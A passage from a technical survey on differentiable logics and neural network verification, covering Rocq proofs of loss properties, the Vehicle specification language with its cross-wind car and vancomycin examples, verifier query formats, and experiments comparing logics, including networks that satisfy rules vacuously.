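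- **Soundness of the STL score.** The original paper had no soundness statement. Because a formula and its negation can both score 0, the theorem holds only for formulas without "not".

Affeldt and colleagues tried other ways to state the STL theorem. If only infinity counts as true, the theorem is easy to prove but empty, because no comparison ever scores infinity. Excluding 0 from the scores would complicate the comparisons and create a point without a slope. The restricted theorem still covers robustness, which can be stated without "not".

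### A slope where the formula changes

The proof of shadow-lifting is short for DL2 because its "and" is a plain sum. The proof is much harder for the STL score because its formula depends on which part is smallest. Shadow-lifting requires a positive slope where all the parts are equal, which is exactly where the smallest part changes. If one part rises, the others become the minimum, but if it falls, it becomes the minimum and every other part's distance from the minimum changes.

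The proof computes the slope separately from above and from below and shows that the two agree. For n equal parts, both slopes are 1/n. With two margins of −2 and ν = 1, changing one by 0.01 moves the score by about 0.005 in the same direction. Gödel's plain minimum fails this test. Raising one of two equal parts leaves the minimum unchanged, while lowering it lowers the minimum by the same amount, so the two slopes differ.

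The limit from below leads to a fraction whose top and bottom both approach 0. L'Hôpital's rule finds the limit of such a fraction by replacing the top and bottom with their slopes. Rocq's analysis library had neither this rule nor partial derivatives, so Affeldt and colleagues added them. The textbook proof of the rule relies on the unstated assumption that both functions equal 0 at the endpoint, so they had to construct functions for which this is true in the formal proof. Their first proof of the STL result was about ten times as long as the proofs for DL2 and the product logic.

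Both versions attribute the failure of shadow-lifting in the Łukasiewicz and Yager logics to the kinks that a minimum or maximum creates. The flat part of the "and" explains the failure better. In Łukasiewicz's logic, the slope of the "and" is 1 when both parts have degree 0.9 and 0 when both have degree 0.4.

A proof assistant doesn't check whether a theorem is the one its user intended. As printed in the 2024 paper, the lemma about the STL formula for negative margins assumes that the common margin is positive, but the score uses its other formula for positive margins. The same calculation gives 1/n for negative margins, so the conclusion holds once the assumption is corrected.

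Both versions also conjecture that shadow-lifting would still hold without the condition that the parts are equal. This is false for the STL score, because its loss can rise when one part becomes truer.

### "For all" over a continuous region

Both versions leave out "for every x", although almost every property of a network begins with it. Over a finite list, "for all" is a long "and", but a box of images contains infinitely many inputs, and none of the obvious ways to extend "and" to them works well.

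The worst loss in the region matches the meaning of "for all", but nobody can compute it during training, and its gradient comes from a single input. Adding up the losses, as DL2 does for "and", gives infinity whenever the property fails on a whole patch of inputs. QLL's soft maximum also grows without limit as the number of inputs increases, even if the property holds at all of them.

*On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning* (Capucci, 2024) replaces the sum with an average. It puts a probability distribution on the region and interprets "for all" as a p-mean, where p is the hardness. In terms of losses, this is the soft "for every" from the earlier example about rare violations, (1/p) ln(average of e^(p × loss)). "There exists" uses the same formula but negates the losses first and the result afterward. Either value always lies between the lowest and highest loss in the region, however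 large the region is. Many logical laws still hold. For example, "for every x and every y" has the same value in either order, and "if some x satisfies A, then B" has the same value as "for every x, if A then B".

The p-mean can't exceed the worst loss and usually falls below it, so it can count a false statement as true. Suppose a statement about ten classes holds by 2 for nine of them and fails by 0.5 for the tenth. With p = 1, the soft "and" is about 1.05, which correctly counts as false, but the p-mean is lower by ln 10, at about −1.25, which counts as true. The soft "and" can make only the safer error of counting a true statement as false.

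At infinite hardness the p-mean becomes the worst loss outside sets of inputs that have probability zero, so "for all" means "for almost all". This makes no difference to most properties of networks. If a continuous network violates "s₁ ≤ s₀" at one input in a box, it also violates it at nearby inputs, and together these have positive probability under any distribution that covers the box. The difference can matter for strict inequalities. The claim that x² is greater than 0 for every x between −1 and 1 fails only at x = 0, and that failure doesn't affect the p-mean at infinite hardness.

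In ordinary logic, a claim about a whole region can't be truer than the same claim about part of it. This law also fails at finite hardness. Suppose the loss is 1 on the first half of a region and −1 on the second. With p = 1, "for all" has a loss of about 0.43 on the whole region but 1 on the first half alone. Capucci states that means keep this law, but it holds only if the smaller region keeps its original share of the probability instead of getting its own distribution. The result is then no longer a mean.

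In *Quantifiers for Quantitative Logics in Coq*, Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues began to formalise p-means. They had encoded the definition and listed ten properties to prove. One property states that, for every p, the mean over part of a region is never higher than the mean over the whole. This is false for "for all", whose extreme case in their notation is the minimum, because leaving out inputs can raise a minimum but never lower it. An attempted proof would expose the mistake. They had already found a bug in the library's definition of powers.

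Capucci's 2024 paper still lacked a proof system for these quantifiers and describes two failed attempts at a more abstract semantics. *A Second Taste of Quantitative Logic* (Capucci, 2025) sketches a new semantics for QLL with quantifiers. *Quantifiers for Differentiable Logics in Rocq* (Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) still describes soundness and completeness as goals. Bailitis and colleagues (2026) have also started to formalise QLL in Rocq. The finished formalisation would let a computer check QLL's adequacy theorem.

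### From a proof to a program

A theorem in Rocq is about a mathematical function, but engineers usually train networks with a separate program. Someone has to copy the rules from one to the other, and the mistakes in published versions of DL2's and Yager's rules show how easy it is to get this wrong.

Chevallier, Fleuriot and colleagues (2025) closed this gap for temporal properties with another proof assistant, Isabelle. They defined a loss for these properties, proved it correct and generated the training code from the formal definitions, so nobody had to copy the rules by hand. In 2022, Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot had proposed certifying this kind of training with a theorem prover.

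The proofs use exact real numbers, but the generated code rounds. For example, a direct implementation of QLL computes e^(p × loss). With p = 5 and a loss of 18, this is e⁹⁰, which is too large for the single-precision numbers that networks commonly use. The program would return an infinite loss for an "and" with one part at 18 and the rest small, although the exact value is about 18. Programmers avoid this by subtracting the largest value before taking exponentials, but a theorem about real numbers holds whether or not the code does this.

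The Rocq proofs also do not cover the search for violations or the trained network, so an engineer still needs a verifier to check whether the property holds.

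## Languages that compile one property to a loss, a verifier query and a proof

To train a network with a logical loss, verify it, and then prove something about the machine it controls, an engineer needs the same property in three forms: a loss for the training code, inequalities over the network's inputs and outputs for the verifier, and a lemma about a function for the proof assistant. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) write in *Vehicle* that engineers usually write all three by hand and judge informally whether they agree. If they don't, the verifier can prove one property while the safety argument for the machine relies on another.

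Vehicle is a language whose compiler turns one specification into a loss, a verifier query and a proof. Its standard example is a car with a neural controller.

### A car in a cross-wind

The car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while the wind pushes it sideways. At each time step, a sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line, with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The wind speed changes by at most 1 metre per step. The network f takes the current reading s and the previous reading r and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives.

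The proof needs one fact about the network. Whenever s and r both lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

−1.25 < f(s, r) + 2s − r < 1.25.

The expression 2s − r predicts the car's next position if it keeps moving as it did between the two readings, so the network has to cancel all but 1.25 metres of the predicted drift. Wind can make the prediction wrong by up to 1 metre. Sensor error can add at most 0.5 metres from the current reading, which is doubled in the expression, and 0.25 metres from the previous one. Since 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3, the car stays less than 3 metres from the centre line, and so on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, so the same argument applies at the next step and, by induction, to a drive of any length.

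For example, if s is 2 metres and r is 1.5 metres, then 2s − r is 2.5, so the network must return a value between −3.75 and −1.25.

The formula f(s, r) = r − 2s would do this perfectly without a network. In *Vehicle*, the first paper on the language, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) used a network with more than 20,000 nodes, which they acknowledged was far more than the problem needed. They wanted to show that the method works on large networks, because recent proofs in Coq had involved networks of only 10 or 20 nodes.

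### The embedding gap

Networks learn best when their inputs are small numbers of similar size, so the surrounding software usually rescales them first. In the 2025 version of the car example, the software adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8, which maps the range from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1. A reading of 3.25 metres becomes 7.25/8 = 0.90625, and −3.25 becomes 0.09375.

A verifier analyses the network alone, so its query has to use the rescaled inputs, x₀ = (s + 4)/8 and x₁ = (r + 4)/8. Substituting s = 8x₀ − 4 and r = 8x₁ − 4 turns 2s − r into 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. If y is the network's output, a violation is a point with x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 at which either

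y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25 or y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75.

These numbers are hard to recognise as road measurements, so a mistake in them is easy to miss. Suppose an engineer forgets to convert the rescaled readings back to metres in the output rule. Readings of 2 and 1.5 metres become 0.75 and 0.6875, so 2x₀ − x₁ is about 0.81, and a network that returns 0 passes. In metres, 2x₀ − x₁ is 2.5, twice the limit.

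Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two levels. Verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary rescaling code, and proof assistants struggle with the thousands of meaningless inequalities that an image network would need.

### From one specification to three outputs

The Vehicle specification for the car fits on a page. A network declaration gives the controller's name and type, with two numbers in and one number out. The engineer supplies the network file when running the compiler, so the specification contains no weights. A function defines the rescaling, and a property declaration states in metres that every safe pair of readings leads to a safe output. Parameter and dataset declarations stand for values that the engineer supplies later. A parameter is a single value, such as the sensor's maximum error, and a dataset is a file of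 numbers.

The type checker then looks for inconsistencies. The type of each vector includes its length, so the checker rejects a specification that reads the second element of a one-element vector. The listing in the 2025 paper contains this mistake. It declares the output rule's argument to be the controller's one-element output, but the rule reads both sensor values from that argument. The 2026 version declares the correct type.

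To generate a loss, Vehicle takes the limits on s and r as the input region and translates only the rule about the network. Writing u for f(s, r) + 2s − r, the DL2 loss is

max(u − 1.25, 0) + max(−1.25 − u, 0),

apart from DL2's extra constant for strict inequalities. For readings of 2 and 1.5 metres and an output of 0, u is 2.5 and the loss is 1.25. The engineer's Python code only has to name the file, the property and the logic. The 2025 version offered DL2 and the Gödel, product, Łukasiewicz and Yager logics.

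To verify the trained network, Vehicle negates the property and produces the two queries derived above, one for each way of breaking the rule. If Marabou finds a solution to either, Vehicle converts it back to metres, so the engineer sees a counterexample at 2 and 1.5 metres instead of 0.75 and 0.6875. Vehicle cannot prove more than Marabou can. If a specification multiplies two unknowns or places "there exists" inside "for every", the compiler reports an error and uses its type checker to show where the problem arose, which helps because some specifications are more than 300 lines long.

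The conversion is harder when a property combines its variables before passing them to the network. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, give the example of a property about two numbers a₀ and a₁ in which the network's inputs are x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁. A query can contain only the network's inputs and outputs, so the compiler has to rewrite a₀ as (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ as (x₀ − x₁)/2. Standard elimination takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables, or about 480 million steps for a small image of 784 pixels. Their algorithm solves for a whole vector or image at once where possible and for single elements otherwise. With it, compilation time grew in proportion to the input size, and all ten ACAS Xu properties compiled into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds.

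For the system-level proof, Vehicle originally generated code only for the proof assistant Agda. The code declares the controller as a function without a definition and states the rule as a lemma. In place of a proof, the lemma has an instruction that calls Vehicle to check whether the verifier has proved the rule. Agda rechecks a file several times a minute while someone works on it, and verifying a large network can take days, so Vehicle looks up the stored result instead of running the verifier again. It also stores a hash of each network file, a short code that changes if the file changes, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

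### Custom logics and more proof assistants

Users can now also define a differentiable logic inside the specification. They supply values for "true" and "false", six comparisons, "not", and two versions each of "and" and "or". The interface constrains only the types of these items, so it can accept a logic that makes no sense.

*Differentiable Logics*, a page of Vehicle's manual, gives an example logic that contains mistakes. It resembles DL2, with a million standing for "false", but it gives "a = b" the value −|a − b| and "a ≠ b" the value |a − b|. If a is 5 and b is 2, the equality gets −3, and gradient descent lowers it further by pushing the numbers apart. Swapping the signs fixes the equality, but "a ≠ b" then needs a different rule, since DL2 has no negative losses. The example also defines "not A" as 1 divided by the value of A, which divides by zero whenever A is true. Neither the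 soundness theorem for DL2 nor the Rocq proofs about the published logics cover this logic.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extended the export to the proof assistants Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The main difficulty was that Agda and Rocq distinguish between a Boolean, which a program can compute, and a proposition, which needs a proof. "This reading is at most 0" can be either. "The rule holds for every reading" has to be a proposition, because the proof assistant contains no definition of the network and can't compute the answer. Vehicle's users write both the same way, and the type checker infers from context which is meant. For example, a condition after "if" must be a Boolean.

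Adding each new proof assistant took fewer than 1,000 lines of compiler code, compared with about 60,000 for Vehicle's connections to training and verification tools. Daggitt and colleagues then proved in all four proof assistants that the car stays on the road. Automatic tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings usually cover at most a few hundred time steps.

The choice of proof assistant matters more for systems that change continuously. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) built a controller that chooses a dose every 12 hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They proved in Rocq that the concentration never exceeds a limit, using a standard model in which each dose raises the concentration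 to a peak before the body eliminates the drug.

The network must choose a dose D so that the concentration at the time of the dose plus the peak from the new dose does not exceed the limit. The peak is a constant times D, so this condition is linear in the network's output and Marabou can check it. The constant depends on the patient's absorption rate, elimination rate and blood volume V, which are parameters in the specification. With the example rates of 3.5 and 4.5, it is about 0.32/V. The exact value involves exponentials, which Vehicle cannot express, so the engineer supplies upper and lower bounds and Rocq checks them.

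The Rocq proof requires the time between doses to be at least as long as a dose takes to peak. The earlier doses are then past their peaks when a new one is given, so their combined contribution can only fall, and the new dose adds at most its own peak. If the rule holds at every dose, the limit holds at all times.

The theorem counts only the drug from the controller's own doses, not any already in the patient's blood at the start. The same argument would cover that drug, since it also only declines. Nobody has evaluated how well the network treats patients. Sirman and colleagues trained it on simulated data to show that the method works. Satisfying the rule does not show that treatment is effective, since a controller that always gave a tiny dose would also satisfy it.

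### What other languages compile to

Most verifiers, including those in the yearly competition, read queries in the VNN-LIB format. Engineers can write VNN-LIB directly, but each input and output element needs its own inequalities, so a query about an image takes thousands of lines. They can instead write properties at a higher level in *DNNV* (2021) or CAISAR, which translate them for several verifiers.

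| Language | What the engineer writes | What it compiles to |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | A property in physical units, with the rescaling | A loss, verifier queries, and code for four proof assistants |
| CAISAR | A property in WhyML, a language for verifying ordinary programs | Queries for nine verifiers |
| DNNV | A property in a Python-based language | A set of simpler problems that the chosen verifier accepts |
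| VNN-LIB | Inequalities over network inputs and outputs | Nothing, since verifiers read it directly |

DNNV is useful when a verifier supports only one kind of property, such as robustness. Suppose a clothing classifier must never score "pullover" below "sneaker" when it classifies an image as a coat. DNNV can convert the network and this rule into an equivalent robustness problem.

CAISAR does something similar by editing the network. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two networks whose outputs must never differ by more than 0.125. CAISAR can move calculations from the specification into the network's graph, so the verifier receives one larger network and a simple bound on its output. It can also translate support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, into the same form. Alberti and colleagues' examples show that a CAISAR specification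 can apply more than one network, although Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey state that CAISAR and DNNV specifications can apply only a single network once. Daggitt and colleagues' objection to merging still applies, because the verifier checks a merged file that nobody deploys.

Compiling a property to VNN-LIB is simple when the property's variables are the network's inputs, but becomes hard when the property transforms its variables before passing them to the network. This may explain why *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the translation from WhyML straightforward, while Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey needed nine interlocking algorithms for Vehicle.

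CAISAR and DNNV don't produce a loss, so an engineer who uses them has to write one by hand. Vehicle let Flinkow and colleagues train and verify with the same formula in their QLL experiments.

VNN-LIB 1.0 lacked a formal syntax, so solvers implemented incompatible variants, and it allowed only one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language its first precise definition, with a grammar, a type system and an exact mathematical meaning, all formalised in Agda. A query can now refer to several networks, to hidden layers, and to two copies of the same network. Two copies are useful for stating a rule such as "raising this input never lowers the output".

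### What still has to be trusted

The Agda proof that the car stays on the road is complete except for the lemma about the network. Agda accepts that lemma because Vehicle reports that Marabou proved it. Rocq and Imandra record such results as axioms, and Isabelle records them as assumptions. The conclusion therefore depends on several things that no proof assistant has checked.

A bug in Vehicle's compiler could make the query sent to the verifier differ from the lemma in the proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations into losses and queries are sound, and that the two are equivalent "in some general sense". These proofs cover a formal model, but the compiler engineers run is a separate Haskell program. The translation into proof-assistant code has only a short proof on paper, which assumes that the type checker is correct. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey also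 leave a full formal proof of their query algorithm to future work.

A problem of this kind arose in the vancomycin study. The rule says that the concentration must be at most the limit, so a query for violations needs a strict inequality, which Marabou can't handle. The relaxed query also counts a concentration exactly at the limit as a violation. Sirman and colleagues call this relaxation unsound. For a "for every" property it can't hide a real violation, because every real violation also solves the relaxed query, but it can make Marabou reject a network that meets the rule, so they split the rule in two. When the concentration is below 99% of the limit, the sum must be strictly below the limit. Above that, the dose must be smaller than a tiny number ε, which the proof treats as zero. The device must therefore give no dose when the network outputs a dose below ε.

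The verifier Marabou is a large program, and a bug could make it report a proof that doesn't exist. A proof certificate would remove the need to trust Marabou, because it records the verifier's reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check. For example, a certificate that x ≤ 1 and 2x ≥ 3 have no common solution would show that doubling the first inequality gives 2x ≤ 2, which contradicts the second. A certificate for a network contains a similar argument for every combination of ReLU cases that the verifier checked. Imandra has a verified checker that can import proofs from Marabou, but Vehicle does not use it yet.

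A certificate shows only that a query has no solution. A proof about the compiler is still needed to show that the query means the same as the property stated in metres. With both, the engineer would not have to trust the verifier or the translation.

**Arithmetic.** Neither of these would help with rounding, which Vehicle ignores, as many verifiers do. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the problem visible by requiring each query to state its number type. Choosing "real" explicitly permits the solver to ignore rounding, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the result may then be wrong for the deployed network.

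The car example leaves no margin for rounding errors, because its worst cases add up to exactly 3 metres. An engineer who knew that rounding changes the output by at most 0.01 could verify the rule with 1.24 in place of 1.25, but proving that bound requires a separate analysis.

**The deployed network.** The stored hash ties the proof to a particular file in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. Only the Agda and Rocq exports check the hash, so a proof in Isabelle or Imandra would still be accepted after someone replaced the network. The hash also doesn't cover the software or chip that runs the network. ONNX has no formal definition of what its files compute, and a working group that formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format has not announced a release date. The car's software must also rescale the readings exactly as the specification does, and the proof doesn't check that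 code.

The proof assumes a model of the world in which the wind never changes by more than 1 and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. A stronger gust could push the car off the road even if every program in the chain worked perfectly.

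## Experiments that measure satisfaction by sampling and attack

Compiling a specification into a loss is useful only if training on that loss changes what the network does. The easiest way to test this is to train one network with the logical loss and another without it, then check the property at random inputs (constraint accuracy) or at inputs that an attack finds (constraint security). Both measures can overstate satisfaction but not understate it, so a low score is stronger evidence that a network violates the property than a high score is that it satisfies it.

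### The DL2 experiments of 2019

Fischer and colleagues tested DL2 with few labels, with none, and with all of them.

The experiment with few labels used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Of the training images, 20% had labels and another 60% did not. The rule extended the DL2 paper's "people" example to 20 groups of related classes, and required the total probability of each group to be close to 0 or close to 1. Checking this rule requires no labels, so the network could also learn from the unlabelled photographs. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 47.4%, and constraint accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9%.

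The gain in accuracy was not reliably reproduced. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, ran nearly the same experiment with the published DL2 code. On the architecture that Fischer and colleagues had used, DL2 cut accuracy from 51.0% to 32.6% and satisfaction of the rule from 63.0% to 31.2%, averaged over five runs that varied widely. On two newer architectures, it raised satisfaction by 22 and 30 points, while accuracy rose by about 5 points on one and fell by 1 on the other. Li and colleagues were testing a rival method and had less reason to tune DL2, but the result shows how sensitive DL2 is to its settings.

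A network was trained without labels to predict how many steps separate one vertex of a graph from each of the others. The rules were that the starting vertex has distance 0, that no distance is negative, that the distances of neighbours differ by at most 1, and that a vertex other than the start is one step farther away than some neighbour. If the last rule holds for every such vertex, only the true distances satisfy all four. The network's mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.090 for a network trained on correct distances and 0.668 for always predicting 1.

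The experiments with full labels used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows some results for rules where DL2 searched for violations outside the training set.

| Rule and data | Accuracy, ordinary → DL2 | Rule satisfied, ordinary → DL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, MNIST | 99.6% → 99.6% | 0% → 99.96% |
| Robustness, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% → 92.2% | 0% → 99.95% |
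| Lipschitz, Fashion-MNIST | 92.8% → 81.1% | 0% → 98.6% |
| A car looks more like a truck than a dog (and similar), CIFAR-10 | 91.9% → 89.0% | 50.5% → 99.4% |
| Outputs between two images are a mixture of the outputs at both, MNIST | 98.3% → 97.6% | 17.6% → 42.2% |

The robustness figures can't be right for the rule as printed. The rule requires the true class to have a high probability at every image within 0.3 of a test image, including the test image itself, so every misclassified image breaks it. On CIFAR-10 the network misclassified 7.8% of the images, so at most 92.2% could satisfy the rule. Either the search missed violations for almost 8% of the images, or the experiment checked a different rule, perhaps one about the network's own prediction instead of the true label.

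Searching for violations was also slow. Fischer and colleagues put the overhead at roughly ten times the ordinary training time. On MNIST with the robustness rule and 50 search steps, one pass through the data went from 14 seconds to 866, about 60 times as long.

### Four properties, compared across logics

In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained each network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), once without a logical loss and once with each logic. An algorithm adjusted the weight λ automatically. The search for violations was Auto-PGD with 20 to 40 steps from 3 to 70 random starting points. The same paper ran a verifier on a smaller network, but the results here come from sampling and attack. They cover four properties:

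- **Standard robustness**, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No class probability may change by more than 0.1 when each pixel changes by up to 0.4 (MNIST) or 0.2 (Fashion-MNIST).
- **Sign groups**, on German traffic signs. The signs fall into six groups, such as speed limits and danger signs, and each group's total probability must be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. The six totals add up to 1, so exactly one group must reach 0.98.
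- **Even/odd**, on MNIST. If the even digits together have a probability of at least 0.6, then the even digits other than the true one must have at least three times the total probability of the odd digits. The same holds with "even" and "odd" exchanged.
- **Class similarity**, on CIFAR-10. There is one rule for each of the ten classes, such as "if cat has a probability of at least 0.1, dog is at least as probable as frog".

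Standard robustness is a single comparison, so all the fuzzy logics give it the same loss.

| Data and training | Accuracy | Constraint accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.2% | 79.4% | 0.02% |
| MNIST, DL2 | 93.0% | 99.4% | 80.8% |
| MNIST, fuzzy | 91.0% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.8% | 55.8% | 0.02% |
| Fashion-MNIST, DL2 | 79.2% | 99.7% | 58.1% |
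| Fashion-MNIST, fuzzy | 75.2% | 99.6% | 86.9% |

Both kinds of loss made violations much harder to find, but they also lowered accuracy, by up to 14.6 points on Fashion-MNIST. The comparison is fair because both losses increase with the same quantity, the largest change d in any probability, and so give the attack the same directions.

The fuzzy loss may have done better than DL2's because of its slope. DL2's loss is d − 0.1, with a slope of 1 wherever the rule fails. The fuzzy loss is (d − 0.1)/(d + 0.1), whose slope is 5 just above the limit and only 0.17 at d = 1. It therefore gives the most weight to inputs that narrowly break the rule, which need only a small improvement to satisfy it.

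### Shadow-lifting did not decide the ranking

Flinkow and colleagues tested five logics on the sign-group rule, and the two with shadow-lifting, DL2 and the product logic, had the lowest constraint security. Shadow-lifting means that improving any part of a conjunction improves the whole, so it should have helped with this rule, which joins six requirements with "and". Constraint security was 63.6% after ordinary training, 88.6% with DL2, 92.8% with the product logic, 93.1% with Yager's, 93.6% with Gödel's and 94.2% with Łukasiewicz's. Accuracy stayed between 98.0% and 98.7% throughout.

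This may be because the probabilities in the rule add up to 1, so raising one group towards 0.98 lowers the others towards 0.02. Improving the worst part alone, as Gödel's "and" does, therefore improves the rest too. The paper also gives only one figure per logic, with no measure of variation between runs, so the 1.4-point gap among the fuzzy logics could be noise.

On another task the order was nearly the reverse. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits when the only labels were the sums of pairs. Accuracy on single digits was 91.7% with the product logic, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz's and 82.9% with Gödel's. The two digits are separate images, so improving the prediction for one doesn't improve the other, and an "and" that sends its gradient only to the less true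 part improves only one of the two predictions at each step. No single property of the "and" predicts the result on both tasks.

### Satisfying a rule by making its "if" false

The other two properties contain implications, and the networks satisfied these rules in unintended ways. The table gives percentages. It omits accuracy on the even/odd task because this was between 90% and 92% for every logic. The comparison uses bᵃ for Yager's implication, where a and b are the degrees of truth of the premise and conclusion. It also includes a version of the product implication steepened by a sigmoid function.

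| Logic and implication | Even/odd: constraint security | Similarity: accuracy | Similarity: constraint accuracy | Similarity: constraint security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.2 | 62.8 | 65.0 | 37.0 |
| DL2 | 72.4 | 65.5 | 78.2 | 61.7 |
| Gödel, residual | 89.5 | 58.9 | 65.1 | 86.1 |
| Product, residual | 48.3 | 52.5 | 97.7 | 79.7 |
| Gödel, "not A or B" | 77.6 | 13.9 | 99.4 | 21.8 |
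| Łukasiewicz | 99.9 | 18.7 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| Product, "not A or B" | 99.9 | 13.1 | 99.9 | 13.3 |
| Product, steepened | 99.7 | 16.1 | 99.2 | 9.5 |
| Yager | 99.6 | 16.6 | 99.5 | 24.6 |

On class similarity, five of the eight logics cut accuracy from 63% to below 20%. Flinkow and colleagues explain that the networks satisfied the rule "if cat, then dog over frog" vacuously, by giving "cat" a low probability even in photographs of cats.

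A network can do this for at most nine of the ten classes, because ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be below 0.1. Suppose it gives every photograph a probability of 0.95 for "ship" and 0.05 for "airplane". Nine of the premises are then false, and the tenth rule, that a ship looks more like an airplane than a deer, holds. This network satisfies every rule at every input but classifies only 10% of the photographs correctly. The five collapsed networks were between 13% and 19% accurate, and most of them did not gain security. With the product logic's "not A or B", 99.9% of the test points passed at a random input, but the attack found violations near 87% of the test points.

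The even/odd rule hides the same behaviour because accuracy doesn't suffer. The totals for even and odd digits can't both reach 0.6, so at least one half of the rule is always vacuous, and each half should be vacuous about half the time. With Łukasiewicz's logic, Yager's and the two "not A or B" forms of the product logic, the half about even digits was never vacuous and the half about odd digits always was. The networks therefore gave the even digits at least 0.6 whatever the image showed. (The paper describes this the other way round, with the odd digits always above the threshold, but the rates it reports imply this version.)

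Such a network can still read digits. For an image of a 7, it could give 0.25 to "7" and 0.15 to each of the five even digits. The label is correct because 7 has the highest probability, and the rule holds because the even digits total 0.75, three times 0.25. The rule was meant to teach the difference between even and odd, but this network would give a probability of 0.75 that the 7 is even.

With Gödel's residual implication, the two halves were vacuous 94.5% and 95.0% of the time, so both were vacuous at the same time in at least 89.4% of cases. The network passed by not clearly predicting either even or odd. Its constraint security was 89.5%, so nearly all of its success may have been vacuous.

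### Pressure from images that the rule is not about

He, Dai and Li (2022) named this tendency "implication bias" in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. A loss has this bias if making a premise that is already nearly false even less true can lower the loss further. They show that the "not A or B" forms of the product and Gödel logics have it, as do Łukasiewicz's implication and the steepened product.

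They traced the damage to images that have nothing to do with the rule. In a small experiment, each data point had a colour and a shape, and the network trained on labels for the shapes only, plus the rule "if blue, then circle". Most points were neither blue nor circular, and each of them pushed the network slightly away from predicting blue. The network stopped predicting blue, although it had classified the colours correctly at the start.

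The same arithmetic applies to the CIFAR-10 rules. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a ship probabilities of 0.05 for cat, 0.01 for dog and 0.03 for frog. The premise "cat ≥ 0.1" is false, so the rule holds. But the fuzzy comparison gives the premise a degree of truth of 0.67 and the conclusion 0.5, so the product logic's "not A or B" has a loss of 0.33. Lowering the cat probability to 0.025 cuts this loss to 0.20. Nine in ten photographs show something other than a cat, and training on any of them can lower the cat probability in this way.

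DL2 gives the same photograph a loss of 0, because one side of its "or" is true. On a confident photograph of a cat, with cat 0.9, dog 0.01 and frog 0.03, the DL2 loss is 0.8 × 0.02. Its slope is 0.8 with respect to the frog probability and only 0.02 with respect to the cat probability, so training mostly corrects the conclusion, unlike when the premise holds only narrowly. Gödel's residual implication has no slope with respect to the premise. These two logics had the highest accuracy. The explanation fits the product logic's residual implication less well, since it does push the premise down yet lost only ten points.

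These results contradict most of the paper's predictions from the formulas. It had judged implications by whether training raises the conclusion when the premise is true and lowers the premise when the conclusion is false. Only the product logic's "not A or B" did both properly, and it produced the least accurate network on CIFAR-10. Lowering the premise is how a network satisfies a rule vacuously. The paper had also found DL2's implication unsuitable for learning, but DL2 was the only logic that beat ordinary training on accuracy. Łukasiewicz's logic, which preserves the classical laws best, fell to 18.7% accuracy, while Gödel's, which preserves them worst, kept 58.9%. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that strong slopes matter more than any of these properties, although a strong slope on the premise did harm in this experiment.

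### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to write the premise so that the network can't change it. Fischer and colleagues' similarity rule began "if the label is car", where the label comes from the dataset. The network can satisfy this rule on a photograph of a car only by ranking "truck" above "dog". Accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. Flinkow and colleagues replaced such a premise with a condition on the network's output because they wanted to compare implications, and all the fuzzy logics behave alike when the premise is either true or false. Their experiment shows what can go wrong when the premise depends on the network's output, a problem that an engineer with labelled data can often avoid.

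Without labels, one can still reduce the influence of irrelevant images. He and colleagues either drop rule losses below a threshold from the average or square the losses, which shrinks the small ones most. They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs that stood for digits in addition equations, with 100 rules such as "if the first digit is 5 and the second is 2, the answer is 07". With eight labelled photographs per class, accuracy was 19% with the ordinary product loss and 85% with the threshold. On a CIFAR-100 task with weaker rules and ten labels per class, accuracy was 45.2% without rules, 44.5% with the product loss and 45.6% with the best corrected version, so the correction mostly undid the harm that the rules had caused.

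Li and colleagues change the translation itself. They call the problem shortcut satisfaction and demonstrate it with MNIST. They removed the labels from all the 6s and supplied a rule instead: if an image turned upside down looks like a 9, the image is a 6. The results for the 6s in the test set were:

| Training | Upside-down image not classified as 9 | Image classified as 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 0% |
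| DL2 | 91.3% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | 49.7% | 97.7% |

The ordinary network classified most upside-down 6s as 9s, as it should. DL2 training removed that ability and taught the network nothing about 6s.

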